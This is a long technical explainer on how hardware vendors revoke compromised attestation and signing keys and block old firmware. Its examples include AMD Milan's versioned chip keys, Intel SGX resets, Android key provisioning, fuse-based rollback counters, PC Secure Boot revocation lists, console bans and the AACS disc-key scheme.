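| Firmware version | Number of times the chip hashes the root seed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 250 |
| 6 | 249 |
| 7 | 248 |

Anyone with the seed for version 6 can hash it once to get the seed for version 5. Going from version 5 to version 6 would mean reversing the hash, which is infeasible.

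*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the chip gives version 6 firmware a further hash of seed(6), which leads to the current key, and seed(5), which leads to the keys for all earlier versions. The firmware does not receive seed(6) itself. An attacker who breaks into version 5 firmware can therefore compute the keys for versions 0 to 5 but not the key for version 6. A verifier that requires at least version 6 will reject that attacker's attestations.

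AMD deliberately allowed newer firmware to compute the keys for earlier versions, so a server can run new firmware while still signing with an older key. This could help an operator whose customers do not yet have the new certificate.

Several components have their own version numbers, including the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. The chip processes them in order, starting each component's chain from the result of the previous one. A thief who has the seed for an old bootloader can choose any version number up to 255 for the later components. The verifier must therefore set a minimum version for every component. If it checked only the microcode, the thief could claim the newest microcode and pass.

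The chip's identifier stays the same when the version changes. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a customer sends AMD this identifier and the version numbers, and AMD then creates the matching certificate. On Milan, three of the numbers can range from 0 to 127 and the microcode's from 0 to 255, so a single chip has about 537 million possible certificates (128³ × 256). AMD does not store them. It presumably keeps each chip's root seed, or something equivalent, to compute the public keys, and would have to guard those records as carefully as Intel guards its platform root keys.

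### The Milan root seed

The version chain protects newer keys only while the root seed is secret. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* had already shown in 2021 that an attacker could extract the seed using equipment attached to the motherboard. The attack yielded a Milan processor's VCEKs for every possible version.

Shen and Qin explained in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) that their extraction of Milan root seeds, mentioned earlier, needed only software. An attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to change its stored firmware. A cloud provider's administrator may have both without opening the machine, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from this kind of insider.

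Requiring version 6 no longer helps, because a thief with the root seed can hash it 249 times just as the chip does. The thief could also hash it 155 times and claim version 100, even if AMD has never released that version. AMD's specification says that customers may fetch certificates for future versions in advance, although it also lists requests above the latest version as errors. If AMD issues such certificates, a verifier could not rely on a missing certificate to expose a made-up version.

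Shen and Qin combined two weaknesses. The first lets an attacker run unauthorised firmware. AMD had disclosed it in 2021 and responded by changing how it distributed Milan firmware and raising the bootloader's version number. Those changes would have limited an attacker to the old version's keys, but the second weakness exposed the root seed itself.

The researchers reported this second weakness to AMD on April 8, 2026. They say AMD replied on April 29 that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on the earlier, already disclosed vulnerability. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a public notice dated May 12, describes the first step as a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. The notice does not mention the root seed.

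AMD's answer is correct about the first weakness as long as the machine stays up to date. But Milan processors have no mechanism, such as rollback fuses, for refusing an old bootloader, so an attacker who controls the server can reinstall one. The attacker can then extract the root seed and forge attestations showing the latest firmware.

Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker has to extract them one at a time. But one seed is enough to deceive every verifier that accepts any genuine Milan processor. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, and found that later EPYC generations check their firmware in a way that blocks the attack's first step.

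Revoking the certificates of one affected chip is also difficult. AMD's specification gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so a revocation list can withdraw the intermediate key for all Milan processors, but there is no obvious way to use it to revoke just one chip's certificates. A verifier that knows of a theft can instead block the chip's identifier, which also blocks the chip's keys for every firmware version.

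A provider's VLEK, the attestation key that AMD issues for a particular cloud company, does not solve the problem either, because the chip receives it through a channel that the VCEK protects. A thief who can compute the VCEK and intercept the delivery could presumably obtain the VLEK.

### Firmware hashes or version numbers

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* recommended replacing the version numbers in AMD's derivation with hashes of the firmware, much as DICE does. The version number is a field in the firmware's signed header. An attacker who gets a chip to accept altered firmware can set that field to 255, and the chip will then supply the seeds for version 255. A hash depends on the firmware's contents, so the altered firmware would receive a secret that no approved firmware uses.

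| | AMD's version numbers | Firmware hashes, as in DICE |
|---|---|---|
| When does the key change? | When AMD raises a version number | When any part of the measured firmware changes |
| Can newer firmware compute older keys? | Yes | No |
| What does altered firmware claiming version 255 receive? | The seeds for version 255 | A secret specific to the altered firmware |
| What can a thief with the root secret compute? | Every key | Every key |

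Hashes make ordinary updates less convenient because even an update unrelated to security gives the chip a new key, which needs a new certificate. An operator also can't sign with an older key while running new firmware. Shen and Qin note that AMD could no longer put several releases under one version number. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* concedes that nobody outside AMD can fully judge whether the change is practical, but considers it better for security.

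A DICE-like derivation, which uses firmware hashes, would have only partly protected Milan. Shen and Qin had two ways of recovering the root seed. The derivation would have blocked the one that relied on firmware labelled as version 255, but not the one that recovered the seed directly from the fuses.

Version numbers also help only if AMD raises them after a security fix. On August 11, 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a separate flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the secure processor. AMD had released a fix for Milan in December 2025 without raising the bootloader's version number. Patched machines report the fix through a single bit of platform information. If the other version numbers also stayed the same, a patched chip still has its old VCEK. Anyone who stole that key before the patch could forge a report with the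 bit set, because that key signs the report. With DICE, the firmware change would have produced a new key automatically.

### Intel's factory reset

When the owner of a multi-processor Intel server first enables SGX, the processors generate random platform root keys, which they share and store in encrypted form. The server's platform identity comes from these keys rather than directly from fuses. The server then registers with Intel, which certifies the PCKs derived from the root keys.

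A factory reset discards the platform root keys and repeats this process. The server gets new root keys, new PCKs and a new platform instance ID, the number that identifies this set of keys in its certificates. It must register with Intel again before it can attest. Data that enclaves encrypted under the old keys can become unreadable, so the owner should move it before the reset.

The new root keys are random, so knowing the old ones doesn't help an attacker compute them. The new identity is secure only if the attacker did not also steal the keys built into the individual processors. These keys protect the stored platform keys and authenticate the registration message, which Intel can check against its records from manufacture.

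A thief who has copied only a PCK can't produce such a message. If the thief has also taken the processors' built-in keys, the message would look genuine, and Intel could register a false server. Intel still has to revoke the old certificates, because the reset does not cancel them.

Registration shows that the processors are genuine, but not who has them. A dishonest owner can reset a real server, register it and extract the new PCK with the same equipment as before. A verifier can use ownership endorsements to check whose server it is, but these endorsements don't prevent another extraction.

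A factory reset partly resolves Elod's question about second-hand processors. If the previous owner copied only the PCK or the old platform root keys, a buyer can reset the server and get keys that the previous owner does not know. But the buyer cannot tell from the processor whether the previous owner also took its built-in keys.

### Android's remote key provisioning

Remote key provisioning, which replaces Android's factory-installed batch keys, separates the phone's long-term identity from the keys it uses for attestation:

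1. In the factory, the phone's secure hardware creates an identity key pair. The manufacturer reads out the public key and registers it with Google, but the private key stays in the phone.
2. Once the phone is in use, it generates new attestation key pairs.
3. It sends their public keys to Google in a signed request. A chain of signatures links the request to the phone's identity key.
4. Google checks that the manufacturer registered this identity, and returns short-lived certificates for the attestation keys.
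5. The phone requests certificates for new keys before the old ones expire.

The identity key serves the same purpose here as the processors' built-in keys in Intel's scheme. Someone who steals only an attestation key can use it until its certificate expires or Google revokes it, but can't sign a request for another. The phone gets replacements over the internet, and its owner may never notice.

Someone who steals the identity key can keep requesting certificates for their own attestation keys. To stop this, Google would have to stop accepting that identity, which would also prevent the real phone from getting new certificates.

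On phones that use DICE, Google can also tell from the request which firmware the phone has started. If a flaw in a later layer exposes that layer's secret, Google can refuse requests from the flawed release and resume issuing certificates once the phone has the patch. The thief can't use the stolen secret to pose as the patched phone, because the patched layer has a new key. A patch can therefore repair a phone whose signing key for requests has leaked, provided that the device secret and the layers below the flaw are still safe.

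Google also has to trust the list of public keys from the factory. If a manufacturer generated some of the keys outside the phones, as happened with Estonia's identity cards, the private keys could leak before anyone bought the phones. Someone at the factory could also register a key for a device that doesn't exist. Google would then mistake a computer with that key for a real phone.

### When the thief has the same secrets as the device

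If a thief has copied every secret that a device could use to prove its identity, the issuer can't tell the thief from the device over a network. The issuer needs some other evidence before it gives out a new key, because whoever asks first might be the thief. At Estonia's police service halls, for example, staff could look at the identity card and its holder. A chip vendor could ask the owner to bring in the device, or send an inspector.

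The inspector would also need somewhere to store a new secret. Protected memory that the inspector can rewrite would work, but the fuses that hold a Milan root seed cannot return to their original state. A manufacturer could instead build in a spare device secret and keep it locked until an authorised repair. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, already allows devices to have more than one identity key pair. A spare pair would be useful after a theft only if it came from a separate secret that the original flaw did not also expose.

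Without such a spare, the owner of a Milan server whose root seed has leaked must replace the processor to get a trustworthy hardware identity.

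## Replacing root keys and blocking old firmware

On AMD's Milan processors, an attacker can undo a security fix by reinstalling old firmware, because AMD's signature on it is still valid. A chip can block old firmware by no longer accepting the key that signed it or by enforcing a minimum version number. Either way, the chip needs a record that its owner can't erase, which manufacturers usually keep in fuses.

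### Root key slots

A chip that checks firmware needs the vendor's public root key, but it can store just a hash of that key. Espressif's *Secure Boot v2* describes this design in the ESP32-C3, a small networked chip. The main number in the public key is 3,072 bits long and the key's hash is only 256 bits, so the chip's fuses hold the hash and each firmware image carries the full key. When the chip starts, its read-only boot code hashes the key in the image and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the image's signature. An attacker can't substitute another key because its hash wouldn't match.

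If a chip trusts only one root key and that key is stolen, the vendor has no other key that the chip will accept. The ESP32-C3 therefore has three key slots, each with a revocation fuse. Burning the fuse makes the chip reject everything signed with that slot's key. Digi, which makes small computer modules, provides four slots and uses the first by default.

The vendor has to create the spare keys before the chips leave the factory. Espressif tells manufacturers to disable any empty slots by then, since an attacker could otherwise add their own key.

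Separate slots use a lot of fuses when a chip has many keys. Caliptra, an open design for the security core of data-centre chips, avoids this by storing one 384-bit hash of a list of keys. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the list can cover 4 elliptic-curve keys and 32 keys for LMS, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Storing 36 hashes separately would take 36 × 384 = 13,824 fuses. Caliptra needs 420: 384 for the hash and 36 to revoke individual keys.

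The Open Compute Project includes data-centre graphics processors in Caliptra's scope and lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server processors. The factory burns the hash of the key list into fuses, while the revocation fuses can be burned later. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* warns that burning them later works only if the factory has not locked that part of the fuse memory.

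Vendors can also conserve root keys by using them rarely. On AMD's Versal chips, a primary key authorises a secondary key, which signs the software. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) describes support for three primary keys, two of which the manufacturer can revoke, and 255 revocations of secondary keys. The manufacturer can therefore revoke a stolen secondary key without using up a primary key.

### Retiring a key in the right order

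Suppose a thief obtains key 0. Espressif recommends this order for moving a chip to key 1:

1. The vendor signs new firmware with key 1 and sends it to the device.
2. The device stores it beside the old firmware and checks the signature.
3. The device restarts and runs the new firmware.
4. The new firmware checks that the bootloader, the program that loads it, also has a valid signature from key 1.
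5. The new firmware burns the revocation fuse for key 0.

The fourth step is important because the ESP32-C3's bootloader can't receive updates over the internet, so the manufacturer has to sign it in the factory with every key the device might need later. If the bootloader had only key 0's signature, revoking key 0 would stop the device from starting.

If the vendor revokes key 0 before installing the new firmware, the chip also rejects the only firmware it has at the next restart, including the code that would have downloaded the replacement. Nobody can restore the fuse. If the design allows it, a technician might still be able to use a cable to load a bootloader and firmware signed with key 1, but otherwise the device is useless.

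Espressif also offers an "aggressive" mode, in which the chip revokes a key as soon as a signature check with that key fails. This makes physical attacks harder, but repeated failures could revoke every key and permanently disable the device.

The safe order leaves key 0 valid until the last step, so a thief may use it before it is revoked. Malicious firmware signed with key 0 might burn the fuses that revoke the vendor's other keys, leaving only the stolen one valid. To limit such sabotage, the Open Compute Project requires chips to authorise any fuse burning after manufacture, but lets the chip's designer choose the method.

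### Rollback counters

If the firmware has a flaw but the signing key is safe, the vendor can raise the minimum firmware version and keep the key. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes how this works for Caliptra, where the chip rejects any release whose security version number is below the minimum in its fuses.

The counter can't use ordinary binary numbers, because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would mean clearing a fuse. The chip instead burns one more fuse for each increase:

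minimum 1: 0001  
minimum 2: 0011  
minimum 3: 0111

Sixteen fuses can count only to 16, whereas 16 ordinary bits can count to 65,535. CHIPS Alliance recommends three copies of each fuse, because a burned fuse sometimes reads as unburned. The chip treats the bit as set if any copy reads 1. With three copies, a 16-step counter takes 48 fuses.

Consider a chip with 4 key slots and 16 usable counter steps. If the vendor raises the minimum twice a year, the counter lasts

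16 / 2 = 8 years

Once the counter fuses run out, the chip keeps working and still rejects versions below 16. But if someone finds a flaw in version 16, the vendor can release version 17 but can't use a counter fuse to block version 16. It could instead sign version 17 with the next root key and retire the old key, which would block everything the old key signed. The four slots allow three such replacements, enough for another year and a half at the same rate. The vendor would then have no spare key if a thief stole the last one.

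A larger counter needs few extra resources by comparison. Caliptra's counter for its main firmware has 128 bits, enough for 64 years at two increases a year, and Microchip's *14.4.1 Holding Registers* lists a 255-bit counter.

A vendor can also make the fuses last longer by not burning one for every release. In CHIPS Alliance's example, version 10 sets the minimum allowed version at 7. If version 10 causes problems, the owner can go back to version 7, 8 or 9. An attacker can also install those older versions, so the vendor should raise the minimum once it trusts a release that fixes a serious flaw. A mistaken increase is permanent, so the only remedy is to issue another release that meets the new minimum.

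Nintendo's Switch console has used a fuse counter since its launch in 2017. According to *Fuses*, a page on the hobbyist wiki Switchbrew, the console's fuses also hold a hash of its boot key. Each version of the system software specifies a number of burned fuses. If the console has fewer, the bootloader burns the missing ones. If it has more, the software is too old and the console won't start. Hobbyists' tables give the number as 1 for version 1.0.0, from March 2017, and 19 for version 17.0.0, from October 2023. At that rate, about 2.7 fuses a year, the 16-step counter in the example would run out within six years.

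The counter works only if the code that reads it is sound. A flaw in the read-only boot code of early Switch consoles, made public in 2018, let owners run their own software without the fuse check. Nintendo could ban those consoles from its online services, but it could fix the boot code only in consoles that had not yet left the factory.

### Forbidden boot software on PCs

PCs have to start software from Microsoft, Linux distributors and hardware makers, so they can't block old versions by setting a single minimum version number. Secure Boot, the feature that checks this software, uses a hierarchy of keys and lists. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the platform key at the top usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer. Holders of the key enrollment keys (KEKs), one level down, can update an allowed list (DB) and a forbidden list (DBX).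 PCs keep these lists in rewritable memory.

BootHole, which the security firm Eclypsium disclosed in July 2020, was a flaw in GRUB, the program that starts most Linux systems. An attacker with administrator rights could use it to run their own code before the operating system started. Even after GRUB was fixed, the old versions still had valid signatures, so an attacker could install one even on a PC that had only ever run Windows.

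Linux distributors had to supply new bootloaders before anyone could safely block the old ones, since blocking them first would have stopped many Linux machines from starting. Space on the forbidden list was also limited. On ordinary PCs, the roughly 150 program hashes and three certificates required for BootHole took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available, so three incidents of that size would nearly fill the list.

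BlackLotus, malware that the security company ESET analysed in March 2023, exploited a similar delay at Microsoft. Microsoft had fixed a flaw in the Windows boot manager in January 2022 but had not added the old boot managers to the forbidden list. BlackLotus brought an old copy with it, which let it bypass Secure Boot on fully patched Windows 11 PCs, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026).

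Blocking the old boot managers would also have disabled installation discs, recovery drives and backups that contained them. When Microsoft published its revocations in May 2023, it left them off by default so that owners could update these media first. Its later instructions follow much the same order as Espressif's. The owner adds the new certificate, installs a boot manager signed under it, and only then blocks the old certificate. Finally, the owner sets a minimum boot manager version.

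PKfail was a problem with the platform key itself. In July 2024, the security firm Binarly reported that more than 200 PC models used a test key whose private half had leaked. Manufacturers had shipped the key even though its certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Someone with that key could authorise a new KEK and use it to change both lists, so adding entries to the forbidden list would not have helped. Each manufacturer had to replace the key through a firmware update for each model, and models that no longer received updates kept the leaked key.

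### SBAT: blocking by version

After BootHole, the developers of shim, a small program that Microsoft signs so that Linux can start under Secure Boot, introduced Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each program carries a generation number for each of its components, and shim keeps a list of minimum generations. If generation 3 of GRUB fixes a flaw, a single entry can block generations 1 and 2 from every distributor:

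grub,3

This takes a few bytes instead of a separate hash for every vulnerable program. But it works only for programs that start through shim, so it would not have stopped BlackLotus from using an old Windows boot manager.

A minimum generation can also block software that people still need. In August 2024, a Windows update raised the SBAT minimum and stopped Linux from starting on many PCs set up to boot both systems. Microsoft had meant to exempt these PCs, but its check missed some of them. Owners could recover by turning off Secure Boot and clearing the new minimum, which would have been impossible if the minimum had been stored in fuses.

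| Method | What one entry or fuse blocks | What runs out | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-key revocation fuse | Everything signed with that key | Key slots | No |
| Rollback fuse | All releases below the new minimum | Counter fuses | No |
| Forbidden list (DBX) | One program, or everything under one certificate | Storage | Often, by resetting the firmware's settings |
| SBAT | All older generations of a component | In practice, nothing | Yes, with Secure Boot off |

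### The end of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Three of Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired in 2026: the KEK certificate on June 24, the certificate for other companies' boot software on June 27, and the certificate for Windows boot managers on October 19. Microsoft had been distributing replacements since 2024. Shortly before the first deadline, it extended automatic installation to many more PCs, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot update released to all, hours ahead of expiry* (2026). A PC received the new certificates only after showing enough signs that earlier updates had succeeded.

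This caution was reasonable because a mistake can lock people out of their computers. Earlier that year, a faulty HP firmware update had left some PCs repeatedly prompting for the recovery key to their encrypted drives.

Windows Latest reported in late July that "a meaningful number of devices" had not completed the change when the June deadline passed. Microsoft (2026) explains that some PCs need new firmware from their manufacturer first, and that some manufacturers no longer support the model or can't supply the firmware.

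PCs that missed the deadlines still start but can't get new boot managers or updated revocation lists, according to Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*, published after the October expiry. A PC with only the 2011 KEK accepts changes to its forbidden list only if they are signed with that key, and Microsoft can no longer use it to sign new ones. If another bootkit like BlackLotus appears, Microsoft may be unable to block it on those PCs.

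Expiry also did little to remove trust in old software. PCs still start boot managers signed under the 2011 certificate, including vulnerable ones that are not on the forbidden list. To block them, Microsoft has to revoke either them or the certificate. A PC that has switched to the new boot manager can fail to start if its owner restores the old certificates.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*, reports that Microsoft will also replace the certificates for Windows Update, the service that delivers fixes. This replacement is due in 2027 and could cause more trouble for PCs that miss it.

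### A new attestation root for Android

Android's attestation root changed in the same year, but verifiers had to do most of the work. Google created a new root key and asked app developers to add the new root certificate to their servers by January 2026. Phones with remote key provisioning were to start receiving certificates under the new root in February and use only that root by April 10.

Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* warned that a verifier that recognised only the old root would then reject most modern phones. But verifiers also had to keep the old root, because older phones can't replace their factory-installed keys and will use that root indefinitely.

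A verifier's root certificate is a file on a server, so the operator can trust the old and new roots at once, test them for months and correct a mistake within minutes. The change did not affect the newer phones' fuses because those phones already request fresh certificates over the internet. Replacing the root that a chip uses to check its own firmware is harder, because the new key's hash must already be in the chip and a mistake can permanently stop the chip from starting.

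Renewing a certificate is even easier if the key stays the same. Google had issued four certificates for its old root key since 2016. The first expired in May 2026, and the latest is valid until 2042.

Google advises verifiers not to download the list of trusted roots automatically at runtime, since someone who tampered with the download could add their own root. Revocation lists need frequent updates, but an operator should review a new root before trusting it.

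Adding a new root does not protect verifiers if someone steals the old root key. Verifiers would still have to stop trusting the old root, and therefore reject all the older phones that rely on it.

### Protecting the root keys

If a vendor keeps its root keys in offline hardware security modules, an attacker who breaks into the company's network can't use the keys directly. Espressif advises generating the root keys independently and storing them separately, on different servers if possible. If a vendor keeps all four keys in one safe, a single break-in could compromise every slot.

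Threshold signing protects an individual key by dividing it among several people or machines, so that only a minimum number of them together can sign. A toy version hides the key 7 in a line, using remainders after division by 23:

share(x) = 7 + 5x mod 23

The three holders receive 12, 17 and 22. Any two can work out the line and recover the key. The first two, for example, calculate 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. One share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some line through it. In real threshold signing, the holders never reassemble the key. Each uses a share to compute part of the signature, and they combine the parts.

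Suppose signing requires three of five holders, and a thief has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of compromising each holder in a given year. If the risks are independent, the thief's chance of getting the key that year is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 if one holder has the whole key. The vendor can also lose two shares and still sign. But the risks are rarely independent, since all five holders may use the same equipment or trust the same administrator. Threshold signing also doesn't help if the holders approve malicious firmware that they believe is genuine.

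Caliptra requires two vendor signatures on its firmware, one made with an elliptic-curve key and one with a quantum-resistant key. It also requires signatures from the chip's owner. A thief with only one of the vendor's keys therefore can't produce firmware that the chip accepts.

A vendor can't revoke a chip's last root key and keep the chip running. AMD warns that a Versal chip will no longer start if its manufacturer revokes a third primary key. The manufacturer can't then send a replacement key, because the chip would have no trusted key to check it with. Leaving a key slot empty for emergencies would be risky, because a thief with the last key might fill it first. If the last root key leaks, the vendor must either keep trusting it, which lets the thief sign firmware too, or disable and replace the chips.

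## Excluding consoles and players whose owners stay offline

An owner who wants to keep using a modified games console after a ban can disconnect it from the internet. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, recalls a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack on giving people devices that hold secrets they are not meant to learn. Companies that sell consoles, films and streaming services have since tried several ways of excluding such devices against their owners' wishes.

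### Console bans

In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360 consoles from Xbox Live, its online gaming service. Their owners had altered them to play copied games. The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009) reports that Microsoft had threatened permanent bans a year earlier. The company told The Register that it had removed "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members, but refused to give a number.

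Digital Trends' *Microsoft barring modded Xboxes from Xbox Live* cites industry estimates of 600,000 to 1 million bans, which would be 3% to 5% of Xbox Live's 20 million members. In *Microsoft Denies Banning a Million Users*, Chalk reports that Marc Whitten, the general manager of Xbox Live, disputed those estimates. Microsoft never published its own figure, so the true number is uncertain.

Microsoft's Xbox Live ban applied to the console, not its owner. Martin (2009) explains in *Microsoft will not apologise for Xbox bans* that banned players could recover their profiles only on a new Xbox 360. The old console still ran games offline. A less reliable source, *Xbox Live Ban Reaches 1 Million* (prateeksingh9977, 2009), adds that banned consoles could no longer install games on their hard drives or play media from a PC. The bans came shortly before the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare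 2*, which had a popular online mode. A law firm began looking for banned owners who might join a class action.

Nintendo did much the same in June 2025, within weeks of launching the Switch 2, when it banned consoles whose owners had used the MiG Switch, a cartridge that can load copies of games from a memory card. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* reports that a banned console could still play games offline, but a factory reset did not lift the ban. Owners lost access to online play and Nintendo's shop. Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo Switch 2 account bans continue* reports that they could still use their cartridges, though without updates, and possibly some games they had already downloaded. Press reports describe individual cases and give no reliable total of banned consoles.

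Some people affected had not modified anything. One person bought a second-hand Switch 2 from Walmart for $50 off and found during setup that Nintendo had banned it. Walmart refunded the buyer, but TechRadar's *Be careful about spending money on a second-hand Switch 2* warns that someone buying from a private seller on eBay might be stuck with the console. Buyers can't easily check for a ban in a shop because the error appears only when the console tries to connect.

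Used cartridges can also cause bans. Tom's Hardware describes a video maker whose month-old console was banned after he bought a used copy of *Bayonetta 3* on eBay. If a previous owner copied a cartridge and still uses the copy, Nintendo presumably sees the same cartridge identity on two consoles, the same contradiction that can expose a stolen attestation key. Tom's Hardware reports that Nintendo is receptive to owners who can show evidence of their purchase, but Android Authority's *The secondhand Switch 2 market is already a minefield of bricked consoles* (2025) says banned owners have no recourse.

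Another wave of bans began on September 5, 2026, and many affected owners said they had used only genuine cartridges. Within two days, several reported that Nintendo had restored their access. Customer support blamed a server error, according to Notebookcheck. Nintendo could correct the mistake quickly because the ban was an entry in its own records, not a burned fuse in the console.

### The PlayStation 3 signing key

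In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that it had obtained a private key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software. The group could recover the key because Sony had failed to randomise a number that must be different for every signature (SiliconANGLE, 2011). Until then, people had needed old firmware to modify the console, according to Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* (2010). With the key, they could sign their own programs and the console would accept them as Sony's.

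Techgage's *PlayStation 3's Code Signing Cracked* noted that the compromised key could open every PlayStation 3, whatever its firmware, unless Sony invalidated the key. But consoles already sold trusted that key, and the games their owners had bought were signed with it. If Sony had simply made consoles reject the key, those games would have stopped working too. Sony could release firmware that trusted a new key and made an exception for a list of known games, but it could not make anyone install the update. An owner who wanted to run unapproved software could keep the old firmware and leave the console offline.

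Sony could still block old firmware from its online service and require the update for new games. These measures would put pressure on owners who wanted online play or new releases, but would have little effect on someone who wanted to run Linux or already had a collection of copied games. The Switch's fuses have a similar limit, because an owner can skip the update that would burn more of them.

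In 2021 fail0verflow claimed to have obtained keys for decrypting the PlayStation 5's firmware. Such keys let people read Sony's software and look for flaws in it, but they don't let people sign a changed version.

### A list of excluded players on every disc

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects films on Blu-ray and on HD DVD, a rival format that has since disappeared. A player does not need an internet connection to learn about revocations, because each new disc brings the current ones with it. According to AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), the specification from the body that licenses the system, a player goes through these steps:

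1. It reads the media key block, a table near the start of the process that contains many encrypted copies of one secret, the media key.
2. It looks for an entry meant for a group of players that includes it.
3. It uses its own device keys to compute the key for that entry, and decrypts the media key.
4. It uses the media key to unlock the keys that decrypt the film.

If no entry in the disc's key block applies to a player, AACS LA has revoked that player and the film stays encrypted. Schneier notes in *AACS Cracked* that keeping the player offline does not help, because the revocation arrives on the disc the owner wants to watch. An owner can refuse a firmware update and keep using a console, but can't watch the film without the key block.

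The key block must let a billion players recover the media key while excluding a few. Encrypting the media key separately for each of 2³⁰ players would take about 17 GB, most of a 25 GB disc. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) introduced subset difference, the much more compact method that AACS uses.

Take eight players and split them repeatedly in half: into 1–4 and 5–8, then into pairs, then into single players. Each entry in the key block is for one of these groups, minus a smaller group inside it:

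| Revoked players | Entries in the key block |
|---|---|
| 3 | All eight except 3 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 |
| 1 and 3 | All eight except 1–4; 1–2 except 1; 3–4 except 3 |

The last row is the worst case for two revoked players. In general, excluding *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries, so 1,000 players take at most 1,999. In simulations with randomly chosen players, Naor and colleagues needed about 1.25 entries per player, and AACS LA gives an average of 1.28. Each entry is 21 bytes, so the worst case for 1,000 players is about 42 KB.

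Every possible entry has its own key, and a player must be able to compute the keys for all the entries that include it and no others. A player that stored these keys separately would need billions of them. AACS LA instead starts with a random secret for each group and uses a one-way function, working downwards, to derive a label for every smaller group inside it. The key for "all eight except 3" comes from the label for player 3 within the group of eight.

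For the group of eight, player 3 receives the labels for 5–8, for 1–2 and for 4. It can work downwards from these to the label of every other single player, but can't work upwards to the labels for 1–4, 3–4 or itself. It can therefore unlock an entry that leaves out anyone else, but not one that leaves out player 3. It needs three labels for the group of eight, two for its group of four and one for its pair, plus a key for discs that exclude nobody:

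3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7

With *n* players, the number of stored keys is ½(log₂ *n*)² + ½ log₂ *n* + 1. For *n* = 2³⁰, this is

450 + 15 + 1 = 466

Naor and colleagues also describe a simpler method, called complete subtree, in which each player stores fewer keys but the disc needs more entries:

| Method | Keys stored in each player | Entries needed to exclude 1,000 of 2³⁰ players |
|---|---|---|
| A separate entry for every player | 1 | 1,073,740,824 |
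| Complete subtree | 31 | Up to about 20,000 |
| Subset difference | 466 | Up to 1,999 |

An attacker gains nothing by combining the keys of any number of revoked players, whereas the keys of about 40 devices were enough to reveal HDCP's master table. AACS LA can also revoke all of a manufacturer's players with about as many entries as it needs to revoke one, if their numbers are next to each other in the tree.

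AACS itself has room for 2³¹ players and seems to store fewer keys in each. A reader commenting on CITP's *AACS* (2007), a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, calculated that it splits the players among 512 smaller trees, so each player needs only 253 keys. This requires at least 512 entries on every disc, or about 11 KB, even if AACS LA has revoked no players.

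### The leak of 2007

An AACS LA spokesman said that each hardware player had its own set of keys, so AACS LA could revoke one player without affecting the others (CDRinfo). Software players were easier to analyse, and all copies of the same version shared keys. By February 2007, people had extracted keys from software players that could decrypt every disc sold until then, and had published one of those keys online.

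Revoking the keys of WinDVD, one of the affected programs, would have stopped its paying customers from playing new discs. AACS LA therefore had the manufacturers offer a free update with new keys before the revocations appeared on discs. According to CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), this took months because the manufacturers also had to restructure the software. If they had changed only the keys, the attackers could have repeated their analysis.

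The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due on May 22, 2007. Customers who got them early confirmed that the leaked keys did not open them. But on May 17, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to open the new discs. According to CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked the others.

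AACS LA could identify SlySoft's key and revoke it too. A reader of the blog suggested making a test disc that only half of all players could open and trying it in SlySoft's program. Each further test would halve the remaining candidates, so if the program contained one player's keys, 31 tests would identify that player among 2³¹. But the licence agreement entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice before a revocation so that they could update their products, and discs would remain open to copying for at least that long.

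If attackers need three weeks to extract a new key, as CITP predicted, and AACS LA needs 90 days to exclude it, the attackers have no working key for 21 days of each 111-day cycle, or 19% of the time. Attackers who keep one key in reserve, as SlySoft did, may never be without a working key. A faster response would help, but CITP estimated that pressing and shipping discs would still take several weeks.

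The revocation did not protect discs made before it. Their key blocks still contained entries that the leaked keys could open, and AACS LA could not change discs people already owned. New discs could affect old ones only through a PC's disc drive, which stores the newest list of revoked player programs it has read and will not work with any program on that list. Inserting a new disc could therefore stop a revoked program from playing old discs too. An owner could avoid this by never inserting a new disc in that drive, and readers of the CITP blog reported that people had already altered one HD DVD drive to skip the check.

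One of those readers distinguished telling a device not to do something, which it may be able to ignore, from withholding something it needs. The drive's list works only if the drive obeys it, but the key block works whatever the revoked player does, because the player cannot compute the media key without a usable entry.

### Streaming licences

A streaming service sends the film over the internet, and the device asks for a licence each time the viewer plays it. The licence contains the keys that decrypt the film. Before issuing one, the licence server checks the device's certificate and security level, and can refuse the request or offer lower picture quality.

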